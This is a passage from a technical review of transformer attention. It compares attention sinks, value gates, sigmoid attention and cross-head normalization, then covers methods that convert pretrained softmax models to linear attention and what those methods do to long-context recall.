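$$g_j = \sigma\!\left(8\left(\frac{\|v_j\|}{\sqrt{d}} - \tau\right)\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g_j = \sigma(u\cdot v_j + c)$$

The first, a norm gate, closes when a value vector has a small norm. Each head has a learned threshold $\tau$, and each value vector has $d$ entries. The second, a projection gate, opens or closes depending on the value vector's component along a learned direction $u$. Other models combined the sink score with one of the gates.

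Wang trained three models of each kind at most sizes, using the same starting parameters and data order across designs. The table gives the average reduction in loss, with standard errors:

| Change | 10M parameters, 0.2B tokens | 50M, 0.95B | 124M, 1.6B | 350M, 5.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink score | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | not trained |
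| Projection gate | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | not trained |
| Sink score and norm gate | 0.0177 ± 0.0037 | 0.0106 ± 0.0015 | 0.0087 ± 0.0021 | 0.0187 ± 0.0060 |
| Sink score and projection gate | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
| Norm gate's addition to a sink score | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
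| Projection gate's addition to a sink score | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

A loss reduction of 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%, so these effects are small. In the smallest models, the extra slot's value also mattered. Adding one to the denominator reduced their loss by 0.0160 ± 0.0027, while an extra token with a learned value reduced it by only 0.0025 ± 0.0041.

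Wang concludes that abstention provides most of the benefit in the smallest models and that filtering contributes an equal share by 350 million parameters. But the equal share is an average of three runs, two in which filtering helped far more than abstention and one in which it helped far less. The sink score reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs, and the projection gate then reduced it by a further 0.0115, 0.0034 and 0.0118.

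The split also depends partly on definitions, because Wang counts the factor $Z$ as filtering on the grounds that it depends on the values, although it can shrink a head's whole output much as abstention does. The gates treat different values differently within the same head, which a pure abstention mechanism would not. But the identity of the token explained about 80% of the variation in the gates at 124 million parameters. The gates closed most on newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", so much of the filtering is a fixed reduction for common tokens.

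### Where the unneeded attention goes

In Wang's ordinary model with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0% of the attention, and its value vector was less than half the usual length. With a sink score, the token's share fell to 0.5%, its value vector returned to normal length, and the extra slot took 31% of the attention. The projection gate left 7.1% on the first token but closed on that token's value vector. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that gating the values leaves much of the sink in place.

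The same pattern holds in gpt-oss-20b, a model about sixty times larger than Wang's largest. Wang ran it on eight Wikipedia passages of 1,024 tokens. The extra slot took 48% of the attention in the 12 layers that attend only to recent tokens, and 34% in the 12 layers that attend to the whole text. But in six of the whole-text layers, the first token still received 9 to 17% of the remaining attention, and its value vector was longer than usual. Wang takes this to mean that the heads use the first token's content. The first token could also be a broadcast sink, which adds nearly the same vector at every position.

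Wang then added noise to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. Moderate noise raised the ordinary 124-million-parameter model's loss by 0.110, compared with 0.021 for the model with a sink score and 0.042 for the one with a norm gate. The sink score reduced the share of attention on the noisy vectors from 36% to 20%. With the norm gate, the share was 44%, so the gate must have reduced the noise itself. Stronger noise made the vectors long enough to pass the gate, and the model with the gate then did worse than the one without.

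Wang attributes all of the sink score's protection to the lower exposure, but the damage fell by much more than the exposure did. The ordinary model's sink may explain part of the difference. Its value vector is short, so the noise would often affect it, and heads that should output almost nothing would output noise.

A learned sink does not reliably improve a model overall. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE* reports gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points in average benchmark score for models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found almost no change in training loss for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but perplexity on a separate collection of web text got worse, rising from 44.9 to 48.5 for the largest model. They trained by distillation on 20 billion tokens, so their results may not carry over to ordinary training.

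### Removing the competition too

With a sink score, the effect of a small change in one score on the output is still $w_j(v_j - o)$, as in ordinary softmax, because the extra slot behaves like one more token. With sigmoid attention, the effect is $w_j(1-w_j)\,v_j$, which does not depend on the other tokens, so an analyst could explain each weight from its own score alone.

Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had few sinks and only slightly higher loss, so this can work in practice. Such a model can still learn to retrieve and copy, but it would have to do several of the jobs described earlier differently. For example, an S-inhibition head that lowered John's score would reduce John's weight without raising Mary's.

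Finding a maximum would also be harder with sigmoid weights. In the four-number model, each number gets about 3.44 times the weight of a number one smaller, wherever they lie between 0 and 63. Sigmoid weights keep this ratio only when both scores are well below zero. If the scores were low enough for that to hold at 63, a list whose largest number is 10 would get weights of about $10^{-28}$, too small to affect the output. Higher scores would give large numbers weights that are all close to 1, so three copies of 44 would together outweigh a single 45. Softmax avoids both problems because it rescales the weights for each list.

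In long texts, irrelevant tokens can also outweigh a match. A thousand of them with scores of −3 have a total sigmoid weight of 47, against 0.88 for a match that scores 2. To keep the total weight of n irrelevant tokens below one, their scores must fall below about $-\ln n$, which is −6.9 for a thousand tokens. Without normalization, a head still has to adjust its scores to the length of the text. Dividing by the number of tokens, as in some ReLU designs, limits the total weight but also shrinks the weight of a lone match as the text grows.

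### Competition between heads

A model whose heads can switch off may still use them unevenly. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE* found that ordinary, sink-score and gated models all relied mostly on a few heads in each layer, and that this imbalance grew during training. Penalizing uneven use raised average benchmark scores by 0.15 to 1.40 points.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) proposes a different normalization, in which the heads share one denominator. In its theoretical model, one token in a list of random vectors contains a hidden signal, and a single attention layer must output that token's vector. The signal varies between lists. The layer averages the outputs of its $H$ heads, so a head that does not recognize the current signal adds noise.

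Their Bayes-softmax gives token $j$ in head $h$ the weight

$$w_{hj} = \frac{e^{s_{hj}+b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_k e^{s_{h'k}+b_{h'}}}$$

where $b_h$ is a learned bias. Suppose the biases are zero, one head scores A and B at 4 and 0, and a second head scores both at 0. Averaging two ordinary softmax heads gives A a weight of 0.74, because the second head splits its attention evenly. Bayes-softmax gives A 0.97, because the first head's high score also reduces the second head's influence.

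Sagitova and colleagues prove that if the signal can point in opposite directions, ordinary softmax cannot bring the error close to zero, however strong the signal is. With an extra slot, heads with no match can switch off, so the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger. Bayes-softmax can achieve the lowest possible error on this task when there is a finite set of possible signals and one head for each.

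Bayes-softmax also changed what the heads learned. In simulations with several signal directions, each head with ordinary softmax or an extra slot responded to a mixture of directions, while each Bayes-softmax head tended to learn just one. In a test with images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads mixed several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct ones.

This model has no residual connections or output matrices, and its query does not depend on the text. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant heads do little harm in some other theoretical models. Bayes-softmax also fixes the total attention weight, but across the whole layer instead of within each head. One head can attend to nothing when another finds a match, but if none finds a match, the layer as a whole must still attend to something.

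## Converting a pretrained softmax model to linear attention

Softmax attention scores each query against every earlier token, so the model must store all the earlier keys and values. In a long text, these take up most of the memory, and each new token takes more computation than the one before. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponentiated score with a product of two parts, one computed from the query and the other from the key.

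Pretraining a large model with linear attention is expensive, so researchers often convert a pretrained softmax model instead. Conversion also tests how much the model depends on softmax, because nearly all the model's parameters start out unchanged.

### Two sums in place of the stored past

Linear attention uses a feature map, $\phi$, which turns a query or key into a list of numbers called features. The product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ takes the place of $e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}}$. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, give the output as

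$$o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)^\top S_t}{\phi(q_t)^\top z_t}, \qquad S_t=\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top, \qquad z_t=\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)$$

The query is the same for every source token, so it can stay outside both sums. When a new token arrives, the model adds $\phi(k)\,v^\top$ to $S$ and $\phi(k)$ to $z$, then discards the key and value. With 128 features and values of 128 numbers, $S$ has 16,384 entries regardless of the text's length. A softmax head whose keys and values each have 128 numbers stores 256 numbers per token, so it reaches the same total after 64 tokens.

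The bottom of the fraction corresponds to the softmax denominator. It makes the attention weights sum to one, so the tokens still compete. Many recent designs drop it, and each weight then depends only on the query and that token's key. Something else has to stop the state from growing as the text gets longer. Gated DeltaNet, a popular type of linear layer, does this by erasing. The update that Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, describe has two steps. The layer first fades the whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which gives $\bar{S} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$, and then corrects it:

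$$S_t = \bar{S} + \beta_t\left(v_t - \bar{S}\,k_t\right)k_t^\top$$

(The rows and columns of $S$ are swapped here.) The product $\bar{S}\,k_t$ is the value the state already holds for the new key, and $\beta_t$ controls how far the new value replaces it. If $\beta_t$ equals 1 and the key has length 1, reading the state with $k_t$ returns exactly $v_t$. Tokens with similar keys therefore still compete, but the later one takes precedence, and the state is updated before the query that uses the information arrives.

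### One good match among a hundred fair ones

Suppose a query gives one token a score of 6 and each of 100 others a score of 2. If the feature map is ReLU and the query and keys have no negative entries, ReLU leaves them unchanged. Each linear weight is then proportional to the score, while each softmax weight is proportional to the score's exponential. The table also shows what happens to the weights when the query gets shorter or longer without changing direction.

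| Query | Score of the match | Score of each other token | Softmax weight on the match | Linear weight on the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 3 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.029 |
| Original | 6 | 2 | 0.353 | 0.029 |
| Twice as long | 12 | 4 | 0.968 | 0.029 |

Under softmax, the match gets 55 times the weight of any other token with the original query and 2,981 times with the longer one. Under the linear rule, it gets three times the weight with either query. *Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the query's length doesn't affect the weights for any feature map that scales with its input, as ReLU does. Doubling the query doubles every feature product, and the factor of two cancels between the numerator and denominator. In a design without a denominator, a longer query makes the output larger but leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged.

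Exponential features do not scale in this way, so a query with a larger norm can sharpen the weights, but only up to a point. With positive features, the ratio between two tokens' weights can never exceed the largest ratio between their corresponding features, whereas softmax has no such limit for a given pair of keys. If there are 100 other keys, and each feature of the matching key is at most four times the corresponding feature of any other key, the matching key gets at most 4/104, or 0.038, of the weight, whatever the query.

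ReLU features can be exactly zero, so an irrelevant token can get zero weight. But if there are more keys than features, some keys must overlap, so reading one value from the state also retrieves parts of others.

### Copying, imitating and fine-tuning

A typical conversion takes three steps:

1. Copy the embeddings, the MLPs and the query, key, value and output matrices from the softmax model.
2. Train the new attention layers to reproduce either the attention weights or the outputs of the old ones.
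3. Fine-tune the model on text so that it adapts to the remaining errors.

Hedgehog, a method from 2024, learns its feature map. For a query or key $x$, it calculates

$$\phi(x)=\left[\,e^{Wx+b},\; e^{-Wx-b}\,\right]$$

where $W$ and $b$ are new parameters. The second half keeps information about negative entries. Training minimizes the cross-entropy $-\sum_j w_j \ln \hat{w}_j$ between the original weights $w_j$ and the linear weights $\hat{w}_j$. The developers of Hedgehog had found that earlier feature maps could not match how sharply softmax weights peak, or how steadily they rise with the dot product.

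Benfeghoul and colleagues compared feature maps in Mistral 7B after one round of this training on about 25 million tokens, without fine-tuning. The original model averaged 68.3% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%. Exponential features scored 46.1%, and a version that also normalizes the features scored 46.9%. ReLU features scored 36.1%, little better than the 34.4% the model scored with all its attention outputs set to zero. These scores show how well each map imitates softmax rather than how good the final model would be, because fine-tuning can recover some of the lost accuracy.

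It is also possible to match the exponential on average without learning a feature map. If $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, features of the form

$$\exp\left(\frac{z\cdot x}{d^{1/4}}-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

have an average product of exactly $e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}}$. The approximation improves with more random draws, each of which adds a feature. Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, estimate how many a layer needs from the quantity

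$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the strength of the $i$th independent pattern in the exponentiated scores on real text, and $\lambda$ sets the acceptable error. A pattern much stronger than $\lambda$ counts as nearly one feature, and a much weaker one as almost none. The number varied substantially between layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, so giving every layer the same number of features wastes some of them.

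In *LoLCATs*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025) converted models with much less training. They trained the new layers to match the outputs of softmax attention, then fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. Earlier conversions had needed billions of tokens, but the first version of *LoLCATs* (2024) used 40 million for models with about 1 billion parameters and for Llama 3 8B. The method keeps softmax attention for the most recent tokens, within a sliding window, and uses linear attention for all older ones.

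### A linear part that contributes almost nothing

Benfeghoul and colleagues converted two models in this way, with a window of 64 tokens, then switched off one part of the attention at a time. They did the same with a converted model that the LoLCATs team had published. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the six benchmarks:

| Attention in use | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Published Llama 3.1 8B |
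|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax attention | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear part | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear part only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| None | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Switching off the linear part left Mistral's score unchanged, slightly raised the published model's, and lowered Llama 3's by only 1.5 points. These models had kept most of their ability by using softmax on the nearest tokens, so we can learn little about linear attention from their scores.

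Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the imitation step. If the training target is the combined output of both parts, the window can supply most of it, leaving the linear part little to learn. In Mistral, the linear part trained this way scored 35.4% when used alone, before any fine-tuning. When they instead trained it by itself to match the full softmax output, it scored 47.2%.

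They then tested three remedies. The simplest trains the linear part alone and adds the window only at inference. The second trains the feature maps as Hedgehog does, then fine-tunes both parts together very briefly. The third randomly switches off the window during fine-tuning, 90% of the time at first and 50% later. In models trained this way, removing the linear part clearly lowered the score. All three recovered more than 95% of the original performance, but on the same short benchmarks, which don't test whether the linear part retrieves information from far back.

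### Tasks that need little from attention

In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 3B to use only sliding-window softmax. A window of just 16 tokens was enough for strong scores on these commonsense benchmarks, whereas performance on RULER's long-text retrieval tasks depended heavily on the window's size.

Some tasks do not need attention weights that depend on the text. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained two altered transformers from scratch. One kept its query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its attention weights still depended on the text, because the vectors that these matrices multiply changed during training. The other used fixed random attention weights that were the same for every text.

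| Task | Standard model | Random query and key matrices | Random fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Are the parentheses balanced? | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of earlier tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

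Fixed random weights were enough to judge reviews and add numbers, because the rest of the model could learn to use whatever mixture of tokens it received. They failed at retrieval, where a head has to attend to a different position in each text. Predicting ordinary text also required weights that respond to the input, although learned query and key matrices helped much less than one might expect.

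### What happens to recall

Raje and colleagues tested published conversions on retrieving random facts, or "needles", from texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and on six sets of mathematics problems. Their own method, OPAL, produced the last two models in the table. Each cell gives the average score before and after conversion:

| Converted model | Full-attention layers kept | Needle retrieval | Mathematics |
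|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6 7B | None | 100.0% → 0.1% | 49.0% → 10.6% |
| Llamba 3B | None | 94.1% → 0.7% | 30.5% → 14.3% |
| HypeNet 5B | Some | 99.9% → 58.0% | 58.5% → 6.4% |
| Zebra-Llama 8B | Some | 99.8% → 67.9% | 36.0% → 21.6% |
| OPAL, Qwen3 4B | 9 of 36 | 99.9% → 100.0% | 81.1% → 67.6% |
| OPAL, MiMo 7B | 9 of 36 | 97.0% → 97.7% | 77.3% → 72.2% |

The fully linear models lost almost all their retrieval ability, even at 4,000 tokens. Models that kept some full-attention layers did better, but the models differ in so many other ways that the table cannot isolate the effect of those layers.

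OPAL keeps every fourth softmax layer and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet. Its training uses the original model as a teacher and the converted one as a student:

1. Each new layer learns to reproduce the internal vectors of the layer it replaces (100 million tokens).
2. The whole student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on existing text, first in sequences of 4,000 tokens and then of 32,000 (900 million tokens).
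3. The student writes its own text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token for the student to match (2 billion tokens). The texts start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000.

In the last step, the student learns from text it generates itself. When a linear model makes a mistake while generating text, the mistake enters its state and affects everything that follows, a problem that existing text does not expose. Students that stopped after the second step often fell into repetition or unrelated prose. After 400 million more tokens of training, students that learned from their own text solved 33.3% of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The same amount of training gave 17.1% with existing text and 17.5% with text written by the teacher.

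OPAL's perfect retrieval scores warrant some caution because its training included synthetic retrieval problems of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, similar to those in the test. On commonsense questions, which earlier conversions handled easily, the two OPAL models kept only 87% and 94% of their teachers' performance. But they use about a quarter of the memory for stored context at 128,000 tokens and can produce text about twice as fast when serving many users.

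These models combine softmax and linear layers, so they could also bypass the linear ones. When Raje and colleagues replaced the linear layers with 256-token softmax windows and a few attention sinks, without retraining, the Qwen3 version found at most 1% of the needles at 32,000 tokens. So the nine full-attention layers are not enough for this task when the other layers are untrained substitutes. Switching off the linear layers in the finished OPAL model would be a better test, because training could have made the model rely more on its softmax layers.

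### Choosing which softmax layers to keep

Many hybrids space their softmax layers evenly, as OPAL does. *The Mamba in the Llama*, by Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, had earlier kept a quarter of the attention layers in the same kind of conversion. Instead of spacing the softmax layers evenly, Li and colleagues looked for the ones that matter most. They converted every layer to linear attention, restored one softmax layer, trained briefly, and used KL divergence to measure how far the student's predictions still were from the teacher's. They repeated this for each layer, then converted the model again, keeping softmax in the layers whose restoration had brought the predictions closest.

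With 25% of layers kept as softmax, this raised the RULER score from 0.461 for even spacing to 0.754 in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 0.690 to 0.863 in Qwen2.5 3B. With 12.5% kept, the Qwen score rose from 0.441 to 0.662. Commonsense scores hardly changed with the number of softmax layers, and a single softmax layer was enough to come close to the teacher's scores.

The softmax layers whose output is hardest to imitate are not necessarily the ones that recall needs. When Li and colleagues ranked layers by how much restoring each one improved the match between internal vectors, the 25% models scored only 0.419 and 0.541. Which layers are chosen also depends on the type of linear attention used to choose them. A Qwen hybrid with gated linear attention scored 0.692 when its softmax layers were chosen using gated linear attention, and 0.841 when they were chosen using Gated DeltaNet.

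Selecting the layers does not require the full training run. For both models, all but one of the chosen layers usually settled within the first 25 to 40% of the training used to rank them.

### How much of the gap comes from training

A linear layer might fail to recall a fact because its state has no room for it, or because training never taught it to store and find such facts. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained softmax and linear models of about 340 million parameters from scratch on 15 billion tokens, using texts of 4,096 tokens.

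The linear models predicted most tokens almost as well as softmax. They did worse when the next token completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the text. These cases made up 1.7% of tokens, and the linear models' loss on them was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax's. For a rare word last seen at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token, the gap was 0.52 to 0.85 nats, so the linear models typically gave the right token only 43 to 59% of the probability that softmax did.

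This difference can be hard to see when models are tested with ordinary questions. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in documents from TriviaQA so that the models could not rely on memorized facts. The softmax model gave the new answer to the original question 16.4% of the time, and the best linear model, Kimi Delta Attention, did so 14.4% of the time. When the prompt instead repeated the four words before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% for softmax and 60.3% for Kimi Delta Attention.

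To measure capacity, they trained small models to memorize random pairs of tokens and return the second when shown the first. The number of pairs a model could recall was proportional to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 entries, and depended much less on the number of parameters. They therefore predicted that one layer from their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. When trained on 4,096 pairs in texts of 16,000 tokens, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442, and a simple linear layer, which only adds to its state, recalled 3,018.

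Their language models used little of this capacity. When a 2,048-token passage appeared twice, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the tokens in the second copy, and the DeltaNet model only 56%. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet did hardly better than if it had never seen the first copy. After fine-tuning on copying, it reached 99.8% at that length with the same state size, but the fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%.

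Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results with a milder change in the last fifth of training. They repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a longer context. The linear models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, but their perplexity on two language benchmarks also rose by 2.0. Their loss on distant repeated pairs fell to the level of a softmax model with standard training.

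With both changes used throughout training, Kimi Delta Attention extracted 48.9% of facts, compared with 52.1% for standard softmax. Softmax models also benefit from this training, so the gap may be larger in the fairest comparison. The experiments also did not test converted models, whose copied parameters come from a network that could already recall facts. OPAL's results do suggest that the kind of training matters, because training the model on its own text improved it without increasing the state size.

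### Making heads compete instead of tokens

Xu and colleagues tried to restore some of softmax's selectivity without storing past tokens. Their models compute two softmaxes across the heads of a layer, one from the query and one from the key. The key's softmax controls how strongly a token enters each head's state, and the query's softmax controls how strongly the layer reads from each head. Neither softmax depends on other tokens, so the layer can still use running sums.

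Suppose a query gives four heads gate scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The first head's read gate is 0.71, and doubling the scores raises it to 0.95. A query vector with a larger norm can therefore sharpen the choice of head. But within a head, the read gate multiplies every token's weight by the same number, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. The method helps only if the write gates have already put the wanted token and the tokens competing with it in different heads.

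In models with 340 million parameters, the change raised average accuracy on three retrieval tasks from 19.2% to 26.9% for gated linear attention, but only from 34.9% to 35.2% for Gated DeltaNet. An ordinary transformer scored 49.5%. Gated DeltaNet may benefit less because it already overwrites competing values in its state.

The change had mixed effects on individual needle tests. At 4,000 tokens, it raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at finding a long identification code from 0.0% to 46.6%, but lowered its accuracy at finding a number from 67.8% to 57.0%. The unmodified model also found the code more often in texts of 2,000 tokens than in texts of 1,000, so small differences in these scores mean little.

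The advantage over gated linear attention grew when Xu and colleagues divided a smaller model into more heads. This fits their explanation that heads act as separate compartments. But a layer has far fewer heads than a long text has tokens, so competition between heads is a coarse substitute for the competition between tokens that lets softmax find one match among a hundred.

### Rebuilding the exponential one term at a time

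Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, separate the exponential from the denominator by writing the exponential as a sum of powers:

$$e^{s}=1+s+\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac{s^3}{6}+\cdots$$

Keeping only the term $s$ gives the simplest form of linear attention. Running sums also work for the higher powers, but each feature is then a product of several key entries. For a key with 64 entries, the term with power $n$ needs $64^n$ features, which is 4,096 when $n = 2$.

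Here is the earlier example again, with one score of 6 and 100 scores of 2:

| Terms included | Weight on the match | Features per key |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ only | 0.029 | 64 |
| Up to $s^2$ | 0.048 | 4,161 |
| Up to $s^4$ | 0.141 | 17 million |
| Up to $s^{10}$ | 0.343 | About $10^{18}$ |
| Full exponential | 0.353 | Unlimited |

Many of these products are duplicates, but even without them the tenth power alone needs about 620 billion features. Learned feature maps can use far fewer features because they only have to work on the queries and keys that a model produces. The table still shows why it is hard to get sharp attention with a small state, since a more accurate copy of the exponential generally needs a larger one.

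In language models with about 300 million parameters, adding powers of the scores up to the tenth brought the loss almost as low as with softmax. These experiments calculated the powers directly, without building the enormous states.

Mongaras and Larson also replaced the softmax denominator with a vector norm, which divides the output by its own length. The resulting models matched the loss of softmax models during training, at 300 million parameters on several datasets and at about 2 billion parameters. Replacing the exponential with ReLU features made the loss much worse, with or without a norm.

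The norm works well partly because the denominator divides the whole weighted sum by one number, which never changes the direction of a head's output. The norm just divides the same sum by a different number. The exponentials have already set the proportions between tokens, including the match's 55-to-1 advantage in the example.

However, some of the jobs described earlier need the denominator. A head can count by measuring its attention to BOS and encoding the count in the length of its output vector. Normalizing that head's output separately would make the vector the same length for every count. It would also prevent a head from keeping its output near zero by attending to a near-zero value, because the normalization would enlarge whatever small output remained. Average loss on ordinary text may not reveal either problem, and other parts of the model might learn to compensate.

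### The denominator, the exponential or the fixed-size state?

For predicting ordinary text, losing the denominator seems to matter least. A vector norm can replace it with no visible increase in loss, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's simple linear layer recalled thousands of pairs without a denominator. The exponential matters more. In Mongaras and Larson's experiments, ReLU features increased the loss whatever the normalization. In the Mistral conversion, the model with ReLU features scored barely higher than one with no attention, even though the attention weights still summed to one.

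The fixed-size state is probably the largest cause of the loss in long-distance recall. The sliding-window models tested by Li and colleagues kept both the exponential and the denominator, yet their recall depended heavily on how many past tokens they could reach. Fully linear conversions lost nearly all their recall while staying competitive on short benchmarks. But part of this loss comes from training, since linear models with unchanged states recalled much more when their training required it.

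Hybrid models do not further separate the causes of the recall gap, because each softmax layer that a conversion keeps restores the exponential, the denominator and the complete store of past tokens at once. Mongaras and Larson varied the exponential and the denominator separately but measured only language-modelling loss, so the share of the recall gap due to each is still unknown.
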